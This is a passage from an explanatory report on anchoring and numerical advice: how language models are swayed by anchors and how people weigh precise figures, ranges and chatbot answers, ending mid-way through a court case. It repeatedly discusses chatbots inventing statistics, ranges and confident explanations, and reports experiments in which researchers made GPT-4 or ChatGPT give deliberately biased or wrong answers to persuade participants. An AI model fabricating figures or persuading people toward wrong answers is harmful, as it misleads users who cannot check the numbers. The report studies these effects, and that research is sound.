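| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.39 | 38% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking mode | 0.32 | 33% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 32% | 15% |

The two reasoning models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, were the least affected overall. With both tests combined, the share of anchored questions ranged from 22% for Qwen3 to about 61% for a very small Qwen model. None of the countermeasures the researchers tried got rid of the effect, though reasoning helped most.

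These percentages probably overstate how often models are anchored in ordinary use. The researchers chose questions whose answers the models had not learned. They also ignored the sign of the index, so a model whose estimate moved away from the anchor could count as anchored. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be anchored less often.

### Confidence and resistance to anchors

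Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, found that a number in the prompt shifts a model's estimate less when the model is confident in its answer, even if that answer is wrong. They tested six open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 50 questions from experiments on people. For example, they asked each model how old Mahatma Gandhi was when he died, first with the question alone, then after the sentence "The slot machine stopped on 64", and then after the same sentence with 79. Each time, they calculated how the model divided its probability among nine possible answers.

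The anchor's effect was measured as half the sum of the absolute changes in the nine probabilities. For example, if the probability of "70" falls from 40% to 30%, that of "79" rises from 10% to 20%, and the others stay the same, the effect is 0.10. Certainty was the highest probability the model assigned to any of the nine answers before it received an anchor.

When certainty was one standard deviation higher, the anchor shifted about 0.04 less probability on average. The accuracy of the model's original estimate made no detectable difference. The link with certainty was stronger in models that had further training after the initial stage, such as training to follow instructions. The main results held when the researchers expanded the test to 99 questions.

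Part of the link may be simple arithmetic. If an anchor doubles the odds of an answer that had a 50% probability, the probability rises to 67%, a change of 17 points. If the model was 95% sure of something else and gave this answer only 5%, the same doubling raises it to 9.5%, a change of 4.5 points.

High anchors moved the models' estimates more than low anchors did. In the instruction-trained models, low anchors shifted the estimate in the expected direction only 50% to 64% of the time, so much of their measured effect was disturbance rather than a pull towards the number.

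The certainty in this experiment comes from token probabilities, not from the model's stated confidence. A high stated confidence in a chatbot's answer is therefore poor evidence that the user's guess didn't influence it. The experiment also used only irrelevant numbers, and a user's guess about the actual quantity may well influence the answer more.

### How much depends on the test

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how easily such experiments can produce different conclusions. Vaccaro tested anchoring with nine models from three families, three kinds of system prompt, three distances between anchors, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for handling outliers. A researcher might reasonably have chosen any of the 2,430 resulting combinations.

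The anchoring index ranged from below zero, where the estimates moved away from the anchors, to above 1. In people it is typically between 0.3 and 0.6. A researcher could pick three models from different families and report consistent, human-like anchoring, or pick other combinations and report none. Another run takes seconds and costs pennies, so a researcher can try many designs and publish only one, and readers could not tell. Vaccaro wants researchers to register their models, prompts and analysis in advance.

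Each of the 2,430 results is based on a single question, so averages over many questions would vary less. Vaccaro also presents the exercise as an illustration and takes no position on whether models are really anchored. Still, the exercise is a good reason not to read much into the exact percentages Huang and colleagues report, and not to expect them to apply to a different model or a differently worded prompt. To learn whether a particular answer followed their guess, a user has to test that answer.

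## Precision, ranges and numeracy

Suppose a chatbot writes that 47.3% of small exporters insure their shipments. "About half" would make nearly the same claim, but 47.3% sounds as if somebody had counted. Most anchoring experiments vary a number's size, but the way it is written also affects how much it influences people.

Mason, Lee and colleagues, in *Precise offers are potent anchors*, trace the influence of exact figures to people's habit of rounding when they are unsure. Listeners expect this rounding, so they take an exact figure as a sign that the speaker has good information. If a random survey of 1,000 firms gives 47.3%, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points either way. Taken literally, the decimal implies a margin of 0.05 points, which would require a survey of about 3.8 million firms.

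When people give each other estimates, precision is a fairly good sign of accuracy. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that estimates with more significant figures tended to be more accurate, and that the number of figures gave information about people's accuracy and confidence beyond their stated confidence. Extra digits from a model need not indicate either, since a model can add a decimal place to a guess.

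### Trust in exact speakers

*Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes two experiments in which Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer tested whether people trust speakers more when they give exact numbers. In one, participants saw answers that other people had supposedly given to geography questions, some to two decimal places (20.85 miles) and some to the nearest mile (21 miles). Participants judged the people who gave more digits to be more confident.

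In the other experiment, participants played a game in which they guessed product prices with help from an audience. According to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, 163 paid participants saw suggestions such as $60 or $63, then chose which audience members would advise them in later rounds. They preferred those who had given more precise figures. This choice is reasonable if the advisers are human, since someone who says $63 may well have seen the price.

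*How numeric advice precision affects advice taking* (Loschelder, 2020), a preregistered study of 195 people, found that people used numerical advice more as it became more precise, but the relationship was not strong. They also tended to rate precise advice as better, and these ratings statistically accounted for the effect. The study didn't vary the ratings directly, so it can't prove that they caused people to use the advice more.

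### Smaller adjustments from precise anchors

Precision also makes a number a stronger anchor. *Precision of the anchor influences the amount of adjustment* (Janiszewski and Uy, 2008) reports five studies in which people moved less far from a precise anchor than from a rounded one. Janiszewski and Uy propose that a precise number makes people think in smaller units. Someone who starts from a car price of $28,000 might come down in steps of $1,000 and reach $25,000 after three. Starting from $27,750, the same person might use steps of $250 and get only to $27,000. This explanation assumes that people adjust in steps. The time-pressure experiments described earlier are evidence against that assumption, but the effect could have another cause.

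Several of the original experiments were small, and the first had 43 students. Replication Index's *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 111)* (2018) discusses a later attempt to repeat one of them with about 120 people. Precise anchors again led to smaller adjustments, and the reported statistics imply a Cohen's d of roughly 0.47. The original experiment had also found that precision mattered more when people had a stronger reason to adjust, but the replication found no sign of that. FORRT's *Precision of the Anchor Influences the Amount of Adjustment*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records the attempt as a success. Replication Index calls the same verdict a coding mistake, because the missing result was the original experiment's main finding. The smaller adjustments, which did replicate, are the relevant result for whether precise numbers influence estimates more strongly.

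Mason and colleagues ran four experiments in which people imagined haggling over a price and made a counteroffer. The table shows how far the average counteroffer was from the opening offer. The values of d are calculated from the paper's means and standard deviations.

| Item and participants | Round offer | Precise offers | Distance, round | Distance, precise | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jewellery, 280 people | $20 | $19 or $21 | $9.54 | $8.17 | 0.37 |
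| Coffee, 257 people | $10 | $9 or $11 | $2.56 | $1.97 | 0.46 |
| Restaurant contract, 85 managers and business students | $10 | $9.85 or $10.15 | $4.36 | $3.49 | 0.51 |
| Textbook, 247 people | $20 | $19.85 or $20.15 | $10.56 | $7.79 | 0.54 |

Because the precise offers were both slightly above and slightly below the round ones, the size of the offer can't explain the difference.

The researchers then had pairs of people negotiate over a car. In 74 pairs the buyer made the first offer, and about half of those buyers were told to name a precise figure. Sellers' counteroffers were $3,197 away from precise offers on average and $4,235 away from round ones (d = 0.57). The final prices were also closer to the precise offers (d = 0.49). However, buyers told to be precise had opened about $620 higher, so their offers were already closer to what sellers wanted. They paid $12,932 on average and the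 others paid $13,022, a $90 difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment is good evidence that precision affects how people respond to an offer, but weak evidence that it gets buyers a better deal.

### When experts distrust the digits

In *The too-much precision effect*, Loschelder, Friese and colleagues (2016) asked whether an anchor can be too precise. They note that all 49 earlier studies had found that more precise anchors are stronger, but that nearly all the participants were amateurs. Their five experiments involved 1,320 experts and amateurs.

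In the first, 223 German estate agents, with 17 years of experience on average, and 230 people from other professions read a detailed listing for a house. The asking price was always close to €980,000 but had between two and eight significant digits. Participants stated the highest price they would pay. The regression equations, whose coefficients appear to be in thousands of euros, were:

amateurs: highest price = 543.22 + 29.53 × digits

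agents: highest price = 481.03 + 101.30 × digits − 10.55 × digits²

| Digits | Example of asking price | Amateurs would pay up to | Agents would pay up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | €980,000 | €602,000 | €641,000 |
| 5 | €981,210 | €691,000 | €724,000 |
| 8 | €981,218.37 | €779,000 | €616,000 |

The price rose with each extra digit for amateurs, but for agents it peaked at about five digits and by eight was lower than where it started. Individual answers varied widely, and precision explained only about 6% of the variation among amateurs and 4% among agents. The difference in curvature between the two groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.067), so the contrast is less certain than it looks in the table.

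Participants had also rated how well the seller seemed to know the property's value. These ratings statistically explained the results in both groups, but the precision of participants' own counteroffers did not. This supports the idea that people treat precision as a sign of competence, and counts against Janiszewski and Uy's idea that people adjust in smaller units from a precise number. Agents apparently took cents in a house price as a sign that the seller didn't know the business.

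The experts' distrust disappeared when the seller justified the exact price in a way that made them look competent. This is worrying for AI output because a chatbot can write a plausible reason for any figure in the same reply. The experiments involved human sellers, so they don't show how professionals would react to a chatbot's explanation.

Whether a number seems too precise also depends on the setting. *Context, precision, and social perception* reports two experiments on how people see a speaker who says, for example, "forty-nine minutes" instead of "around fifty minutes". Their impressions changed with the situation. Cents are odd in a house price but normal on an invoice. One decimal place is so common in statistics about exporters that few readers would find it suspicious.

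Knowing about the effect of precision may not protect people from it. *Knowledge of precise offers as a negotiating tactic* (2021) reports three studies in which knowing that a precise offer can be a tactic did not change how such offers affected people's counteroffers. This resembles the finding that warnings do little to reduce anchoring.

### Advice with a range

A range such as "between 40% and 55%" conveys some uncertainty, so it might be less persuasive than a single number. Some earlier studies found that people prefer confident advisers, while others found that people trust advisers more when they acknowledge uncertainty. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) used 12 preregistered studies with 17,615 participants to test whether giving a range makes people more or less likely to follow advice.

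In most of the studies, people predicted sports results. In one, they estimated the total points two American football teams would score. They then saw a forecast from a statistical model. Half saw only its best guess, such as 45 points. The other half also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. Each participant chose whether to submit their own forecast or the model's, and earned a bonus for accuracy.

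| Study | What people predicted | Adviser | Chose advice, best guess only | Chose advice, with range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Basketball points | Model | 18.7% | 25.0% |
| 4 | Baseball hits | Model | 50.6% | 49.6% |
| 6 | Baseball hits | Person, random advice | 31.1% | 35.4% |
| 9 | American football points | Model | 30.4% | 33.1% |
| 12 | Other people's preferences | Person | 34.8% | 40.6% (75% range), 40.8% (95% range) |

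In every study except the fourth, people followed the advice more when it came with a range, and the difference was statistically significant in seven of the twelve. In the sports studies, the difference averaged about 3 percentage points. This effect is small, but it contradicts the common belief that admitting uncertainty makes advice less persuasive.

The random advice in Study 6 is the closest to a fabricated number. Participants' own forecasts were more accurate, yet adding a range still made people more likely to follow the advice. Study 7 compared good and random advice directly. People followed the good advice about 8 points more often, but adding a range had much the same effect on both.

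Study 12 may help explain why this happens. Participants rated the adviser's forecasts as more accurate when they included a range, although the best guesses were identical. They followed the adviser equally often with a 95% range as with a 75% range, although the 95% range is wider. They may have taken the range as a sign that the adviser had thought carefully about uncertainty, without paying much attention to how much uncertainty there was.

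A range also gives people a way to judge their own estimate. In Study 12, among people whose own guess was outside the 75% range, showing the range raised the share of choices that went to the adviser from 37% to 45%. Among people whose guess was inside it, the share fell from 25% to 23%. The pattern was the same in a study of predicted COVID-19 deaths, where the weight people gave to advice rose from 0.49 to 0.56 if their guess was outside the range and fell from 0.43 to 0.37 if it was inside.

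Adjusting an estimate toward a stated range helps when the range is sound, because the people with the worst guesses move the most. But if a chatbot has made up the range, the adjustment can move someone away from a correct answer. For example, a person who rightly expects 70% of exporters to have insurance might abandon that estimate after reading "between 40% and 55%".

The participants were Americans recruited online, and almost everything they predicted was a future event, about which people don't usually expect certainty. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people may be less tolerant of uncertainty in medicine. The results may also differ for a statistic that somebody could have counted, because giving a range could look like a failure to check.

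### Official figures and verbal hedges

Officials sometimes worry that publishing the uncertainty around a statistic will damage public trust. Van der Bles and colleagues tested this in experiments published in 2020, using the kind of figures that appear in the news. According to Gaertig and Simmons, the experiments showed no evidence that a numerical range or confidence interval reduced trust in a scientific source. Hedging in words reduced people's trust in the number, but not in its source. Joslyn and LeClerc found that people trusted scientists' climate projections more when the projections included a 90% confidence interval.

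A statistics office wants to avoid reducing trust in a sound figure, but readers should trust a fabricated number less. Saying plainly that such a number is a guess may therefore be more useful than giving a neat range, which can leave trust intact or even increase it.

Verbal hedges also have problems. Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which speakers tended to prefer words for uncertainty while listeners preferred numbers. Listeners also interpret the same word differently depending on the subject. In one experiment, people took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, even though the two conditions were equally common. Readers may therefore assign a higher probability to a chatbot's frightening claim than to a harmless one when both are hedged with "possible".

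People also combine verbal hedges differently from numbers. Strueder and Windschitl's *Combining Forecasts From Advisors* describes earlier work in which people received forecasts from two advisers. These people more often reached a judgment more extreme than either forecast when both advisers used words such as "rather likely" than when both used numbers. Someone who gets "rather likely" from two chatbots might therefore conclude "very likely". The second answer may add little, however, because chatbots may not be independent of each other, as the World Cup forecasts suggested. Past research suggests that people often pay little attention to whether their advisers are independent.

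Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, objects to rounding estimates to show doubt. A forecaster who thinks there is a 12% chance that the UN will declare a famine in South Sudan might say "10%" or "pretty unlikely" to avoid seeming overconfident. But listeners can't always tell whether a round number is an approximation, and rounding discards part of the estimate. Lewis would keep the 12% and say separately how firm it is. This suits people who know how long they spent on a forecast. A chatbot can also describe its 12% as "only a rough guess", but that description needs testing as well as the number.

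### Numeracy

Readers differ in how well they can work with any of these formats. In numeracy tests, people usually have to compare, convert or apply simple probabilities. In a classic item, people are told that the chance of winning a car in a prize draw is 1 in 1,000 and must work out what percentage of tickets win a car (0.1%). In another, they estimate how many times a fair die will show an even number in 1,000 rolls (about 500). In 1997, Schwartz and colleagues gave three short questions like these to American women in a study of breast cancer screening, and only about one in six answered all three correctly. The Berlin Numeracy Test is harder and is intended for well-educated people. In other questionnaires, people rate how good they are with numbers, which is quicker but measures confidence as well as skill.

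Numeracy affects how much the wording of a figure matters. In experiments published in 2006, Peters and colleagues asked participants to rate students' work after reading that a student had got either 74% of an exam right or 26% wrong. The two descriptions are equivalent, but people gave better ratings after the first. This framing effect was larger among less numerate participants, perhaps because more numerate people convert one version into the other.

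A similar difference appeared with risks. Less numerate participants judged a psychiatric patient to be more dangerous when they read that 10 out of every 100 similar patients commit a violent act than when they read "10%". The wording made little difference to more numerate participants. In another task, people could win money by drawing a coloured jelly bean from one of two bowls. One bowl had 9 coloured beans out of 100, and the other had 1 out of 10. Less numerate people chose the first bowl more often than more numerate people did, even though it gave a 9% chance of winning rather than 10%, apparently because it contained more winning beans.

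Dieckmann, Slovic and Peters (2009) gave readers forecasts of a terrorist attack that contained both a stated probability and a written account of the evidence. Less numerate readers relied more on the account, while more numerate readers relied more on the probability. Chatbot answers often combine a number and text in the same way. If the text describes the situation correctly but the percentage is fabricated, more numerate readers may rely more on the fabricated part.

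Highly numerate people can also read too much into a number. Peters and colleagues asked one group to rate a bet with a 7 in 36 chance of winning $9 and otherwise no gain or loss. Another group rated the same bet, except that the other 29 outcomes cost the player 5 cents. The first bet is worth slightly more:

without the loss: 7/36 × $9 = $1.75

with the loss: 7/36 × $9 − 29/36 × $0.05 ≈ $1.71

Highly numerate participants nevertheless found the bet with the 5-cent loss more attractive. The researchers suggest that comparing $9 with 5 cents made the $9 feel like a good prize, and that highly numerate people are more inclined to make such comparisons. Skill with numbers helps readers see that 1 in 1,000 is 0.1%, but it doesn't help them tell whether anyone measured that figure.

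Willingness to question a first impression may also affect how people interpret confidence. The Cognitive Reflection Test measures this willingness with problems whose obvious answer is wrong. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* found that people with low scores took a forecaster's high confidence as a sign of expertise, while people with high scores tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation itself seemed highly certain. Advisers who made several predictions also looked more expert when their confidence varied, even if it was lower on average. A chatbot that states at least 95% confidence in every answer doesn't give readers that cue.

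## How far people follow figures and answers from AI

The meta-analysis of advice-taking described earlier found that people move, on average, less than halfway towards an adviser's number. They often give AI more weight than that, though the result depends a good deal on the task and on how researchers calculate the average.

### ChatGPT, fellow students and experts

In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024), 87 students in Osaka read 30 Japanese news articles. People had written some, an old AI model had written others, and the rest were a mixture. The students estimated what percentage of each article a person had written, saw an estimate from either ChatGPT (running GPT-4) or a fellow student, and then gave a final answer. The average weight of advice was 0.59 for ChatGPT and 0.33 for fellow students.

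ChatGPT's estimates were hardly any better than the fellow students', missing the true percentage by 27.9 points on average, compared with 28.1. Always answering 50 would have missed by about 40. ChatGPT also gave no reasons, because the researchers had told it to write only a rating from 0 to 100 of how "real" each article was. Their prompt didn't mention the share of human-written text, which was what the students were estimating.

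In 2025, another 133 students did the same task. Those who got advice from ChatGPT gave it a weight of 0.51. Some got advice from university linguists instead and gave it a weight of 0.55, although the linguists' estimates were slightly worse. The students saw no results until the end, so they had to rely on what they already believed about each source.

### A company's AI and a personal one

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) describes an experiment in which 69 people played a city manager for a university course. They forecast quantities such as the number of applications for a municipal grant, saw a recommendation and revised their forecast. The recommendation supposedly came from the organisation's own AI, a personal AI assistant or a human expert, but the researchers had set all the numbers in advance.

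| Supposed source | Pooled weight (95% interval) | Average of individual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation's AI | 0.65 (0.42 to 0.79) | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 (0.36 to 0.70) | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 (0.37 to 0.71) | 0.44 |

Both columns describe the same rounds, yet they put the sources in opposite orders. The right-hand column is an ordinary average of the weight of advice, leaving out rounds where the advice was very close to the first forecast. The pooled weight gives more influence to rounds where the advice was far away:

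pooled weight = sum of (distance × movement) / sum of distance²

Suppose someone starts 10 units from the advice in one round and doesn't move, then starts 100 units away in the next and moves 80 units toward it. The individual weights are 0 and 0.8, which average 0.40. The pooled weight is (10 × 0 + 100 × 80) / (10² + 100²), or 0.79.

The higher pooled weights suggest that players moved a larger share of the way towards the advice when it was far from their own forecast. The weights aren't good evidence that people trust an organisation's AI most, because the intervals overlap widely and each source came with different tasks. Players also learned the true outcome after each of these rounds, which ordinary users rarely do.

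When players saw recommendations from both AIs, their final forecasts gave a weight of 0.37 to the organisation's AI, 0.28 to the personal AI and 0.35 to their own first forecast. Their first forecast had the same weight when they saw only the organisation's AI, so adding the personal AI seems to have reduced the influence of the organisation's AI and not that of the player's own forecast.

People also have to see advice before it can influence them. In ten rounds, players had to type a code to see the personal AI's number. They saw it in 51% of rounds with a four-character code and a ten-second time limit, but in only 20% with ten characters and eight seconds. Twenty of the 69 players never saw it. Automatic search summaries show figures without requiring a step like this.

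An adviser who expects people to consult a second AI could adjust their own number to compensate. Liu and Sinchaisri tried a simple version in which, if the true outcome was 500 and the personal AI recommended 560, the organisation's AI recommended 440. The average final error was 24.9 with this adjustment and 30.3 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The method also required knowing the true outcome, which no real adviser would know.

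### Forecasting with a deliberately biased assistant

Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, tested how a deliberately bad AI assistant affects people's forecasts. In November 2023, they asked 991 people to forecast six quantities for the end of the year. One group could consult a version of GPT-4 instructed to follow good forecasting practice. Another could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before). A control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

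The researchers also asked both assistants for forecasts directly. The table lists the error of the assistants' forecasts, then the average error of the people in each group. Errors are scaled so they can be compared between questions.

| Quantity | Good assistant's forecast | Biased assistant's forecast | People with good assistant | People with biased assistant | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
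| US transport share index | −6% | +13% | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | +20% | +471% | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Bitcoin network's computing rate | −49% | +57% | 2.10 | 1.47 | 1.99 |
| Commercial flights in operation | −4% | +46% | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| AI papers posted in December | −55% | +322% | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Roubles per US dollar | −15% | +70% | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

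Overall, people's errors were 24% smaller than the control group's with the good assistant and 28% smaller with the biased one. Without the Bitcoin question, the reductions were 41% and 29%, and the good assistant was significantly better.

Even the biased assistant helped, because most people have little idea how many flights operate in a day. Before the researchers trimmed extreme answers, the groups' results on some questions differed by a factor of up to a thousand, whereas a forecast that is 46% too high is at least the right order of magnitude. On exchange rates, which are easier to look up or remember, people with the biased assistant did slightly worse than the control group.

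Nobody gave a forecast before consulting the assistant, so the experiment doesn't show how far anyone followed a particular number. People also weren't simply copying the forecasts in the table. On flights, for instance, the group with the worse assistant had smaller errors.

### Is it a bias to follow AI advice?

In *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, Collins (2025) argues that relying on AI is not a mistake in itself. His main example is a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues, in which people predicted whether students would pass a course. The researchers told them that an AI was 85% accurate and chose practice questions on which it was that accurate. In one of the experiments, it was right on only about 60% of the real questions. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its predictions did worse than people working alone, and the researchers attributed this to anchoring bias.

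Collins replies that anyone who uses a source they believe to be 85% accurate will sometimes follow its mistakes. They could avoid this only by ignoring the source, and would then lose its correct answers too. On the questions the AI got right in the study, people with the AI did much better than people working alone. Changes that made people less likely to follow wrong predictions also made them less likely to follow right ones. Collins thinks people more often rely on AI too little, since it beats them at most statistical tasks of this kind and they often make its estimates worse by adjusting them.

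A simple formula shows how much weight advice deserves. If neither the person nor the adviser tends to err in a particular direction, and their errors are unrelated, the best weight is

weight on advice = (own typical error)² / ((own typical error)² + (adviser's typical error)²)

Someone who is typically off by 20 points should give a weight of 0.5 to an adviser who is also off by 20, 0.8 to one who is off by 10, and 0.1 to one who is off by 60. A weight of 0.65 can therefore be too high or too low, depending on the adviser's accuracy. In the Osaka experiment, the students, their peers and ChatGPT were about equally accurate, so the best weight was around 0.5 for both kinds of advice. The students' weight of 0.59 for ChatGPT was a little too high, and their weight of 0.33 for peers was too low by a wider margin.

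Collins's argument is a convincing criticism of the word "bias", but it is less reassuring about fabricated numbers, because users don't know how far off a given figure is likely to be. A chatbot may state Denmark's population correctly and then invent a failure rate for Danish bicycle repair shops. The trust a user reasonably formed from the first figure then carries over to the second.

Experiments differ in how well they can separate anchoring from sensible use of information.

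| What the experimenter does | What it means if people follow the number |
|---|---|
| Tells people that the number is random | Anchoring, since the number contains no information |
| Gives wrong advice without saying so | The advice did harm, but following it may have been reasonable |
| Puts different source labels on the same number | People respond to the supposed source |
| Shows people how often the adviser was right | Following a poor record is hard to justify |
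| Compares people's weights with the best weight | Reliance is too high, too low or about right |

The wheel of fortune and the judges' dice belong in the top row. A chatbot version would have to tell people that the model's figure was random, but most users don't think the figures they get are random.

### Advice built to be wrong

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave people advice from the model Step 3.5 Flash that was almost always wrong. Their five experiments had 3,132 participants, who answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. None of the questions asked for a quantity.

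In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people who could ask for an AI answer. Another experiment also asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, and the average was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. People without AI declined 17% of the questions in that experiment, and their confidence on those was presumably low. But even if all of those ratings were zero, their average confidence on the questions they answered would be only about 36.

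When people weren't paid for accuracy, they got 27.5% of the questions right on their own and 9.2% with AI available. Some must have missed questions with AI that they would have got right without it.

In three of the experiments, the researchers paid half the participants 10 cents for a right answer, took away 10 cents for a wrong one and gave nothing for "I don't know".

| Experiment | "I don't know", unpaid: without AI / with AI | "I don't know", paid: without AI / with AI | Correct with AI: unpaid / paid |
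|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request, payment explained once | 17% / 1% | 21% / 2% | 10% / 17% |
| AI on request, reminder at every question | 32% / 2% | 41% / 8% | 11% / 16% |
| AI answer shown automatically | 35% / 1% | 39% / 7% | 7% / 14% |

Payment made people less willing to follow the AI. In the experiment with reminders, participants asked for its answer on an average of 4.5 of the six questions when paid and 5.3 when unpaid. But paid participants with AI still declined to answer far less often than those without it, which cost them money. In the first experiment in the table, they lost about 6 cents per question, compared with about 1 cent for those without AI. Larger payments might have had more effect.

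Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was wrong, people can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. That goes a little too far, because participants had no way of knowing the tool was unreliable, and several leading models often answered most of the same questions correctly. The effect of payment is better evidence that people hadn't thought hard about whether to trust the AI. Both groups received the same advice, yet people followed it less when mistakes cost them money.

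The results may not carry over exactly to statistics. Someone who thinks a uniform is blue and reads that it is red has to choose one, whereas someone who expects 20% and reads 40% can settle on 30%. People may also be less willing to decline to answer when they can give a rough number.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used problems from versions of the Cognitive Reflection Test, with numerical answers that people could check for themselves. In a well-known example from that test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

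In the first of three experiments, 359 people solved seven such problems, about two-thirds of them with access to ChatGPT. For each problem, the researchers secretly made ChatGPT argue for either the right answer or the tempting wrong one. Those with access consulted it on a little over half of the problems. When they did, they followed its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong.

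People without AI got 46% of the problems right. Those with access to ChatGPT got 71% right when its answer was right and 32% when it was wrong. Access also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, and people who received faulty advice on more problems were not significantly less confident. A later experiment added payment and feedback on each problem, but faulty advice still reduced accuracy.

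Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working one out. They distinguish it from using a tool, such as a calculator, for part of a task. The distinction is hard to draw from these results because the experiment recorded people's answers but not how much they thought about them. Someone who gave the AI's answer might have checked its reasoning and found it convincing.

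They also accept that surrender isn't always irrational, and their figures support this. If ChatGPT is right half of the time, people with access would average about 51% correct, compared with 46% alone. At the same rates of use, access would start to hurt only if ChatGPT was right less than about 36% of the time. Collins makes the same argument. But an average gain is little help to someone who needs one particular number, and a reader can't check a made-up closure rate with simple arithmetic, as these people could have checked their answers.

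### What people learn from feedback

People who follow AI advice sensibly should stop when it keeps turning out wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the first four conversations, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some students and for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it tried to change their minds.

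Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others got no feedback. The table shows how often the assistant succeeded on the fifth question.

| Fifth question | Feedback | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student was unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student was unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student was confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
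| Student was confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, an assistant's record made no detectable difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. With feedback, students relied much less on the assistant that had been wrong, though it still persuaded about a fifth of those who had been confident and correct.

The success rates for unsure students look higher than they should because some of these students would have switched answers anyway. Jones and colleagues estimate that share as (1 − c) / 2, where c is students' confidence in their original answer. Unsure students had an average confidence of about 21%, which gives around 40%. Confident students averaged 95%, which gives 2.5%, so the 48% success rate among them is more striking.

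Students followed the assistant readily from the start, and those who got feedback lost trust when it was wrong. This suggests that many users may trust a chatbot before they have seen how accurate it is.

The conversation itself mattered. Jones and colleagues gave other confident students only a one-line hint stating the supposed answer. Without feedback, the hint persuaded 19% of them when earlier hints had been right and 16% when earlier hints had been wrong. A bare figure may likewise have less influence than one with an explanation, and chatbots readily supply explanations.

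Students were somewhat sensitive to the truth. In their first conversation, which was about something they felt confident of, the assistant changed their minds 84% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 57% when it argued for the wrong one. The right answer's advantage disappeared on questions they were unsure about, and people usually ask chatbots about things they don't know well.

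### Why made-up figures seldom get corrected

In earlier research on numerical advice, people sometimes recognised poor advisers without feedback. Jones and colleagues describe an experiment in which people estimated the dates of historical events. Almost anyone could tell that an adviser who dated the US Constitution to 1450 was unreliable. Language models rarely make such obvious errors with statistics, so a reader told that 2.1% of mortgages are overdue has no reason to be suspicious.

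People also rarely learn from experience that a statistic was made up. Suppose a baker in Ghent reads in a chatbot's answer that 31% of the city's bakeries close within three years. If the bakery survives, the true rate could still be 10%, 31% or 60%. The baker would need a source like the business register to find out that the figure was wrong, and has little reason to look there if they believe it.

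A single probability is even harder to judge. If a chatbot gives an 80% chance that a supplier will deliver on time, and the delivery does arrive on time, the user learns little about whether events the chatbot calls 80% likely happen 80% of the time or only 60%. If both rates seemed equally plausible beforehand, the delivery raises the probability of the 80% rate from 50% to just 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or 57%. Twenty-five such forecasts would give much clearer evidence. About 20 should come true if the chatbot is well calibrated, and a chatbot with the 60% rate would get 20 or more right only about 3% of the time. But few people record 25 forecasts of the same kind and check them.

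Acting on a number can also prevent anyone from learning whether it was right. A client who reads that a lawsuit has a 20% chance of success may settle and never find out how the court would have ruled. Other outcomes, such as those of career or investment advice, may arrive years later and depend on many other things.

Users can check whether a figure is right, but researchers know little about when they do. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed studies of how people respond to false AI output and distinguished doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. Someone can doubt a number but use it anyway, or check it without finding the error. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, and far fewer measured doubt or checking directly. None compared numerical claims with other kinds, so it isn't known whether a percentage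 makes people more or less likely to check an answer.

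## Cases in courts, government, consulting and medicine

In the experiments on AI advice, researchers knew which numbers were wrong and who had seen them. When a doubtful figure turns up in a lawsuit or a government review, someone has to work out afterwards whether it was wrong and who saw it, and the records are often not enough to tell.

### A damages claim in New York

The Surrogate's Court in Saratoga County had to decide in *In re Weber* (2024) whether a trustee had kept a house in the Bahamas too long. The trust held the house for Owen Weber. His aunt Susan, the trustee, sold it in January 2022 for $485,000. Owen argued that she should have sold it many years earlier and invested the money, and he hired an expert on trusts to calculate what the delay had cost him.

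The expert imagined a sale at the end of 2004 that left $250,000 after costs, then estimated what the money would have earned in the Vanguard Balanced Index Fund. His testimony revealed that he had used Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to cross-check his calculations. He couldn't remember what he had typed, name the sources Copilot had relied on, or explain how it arrived at an answer.

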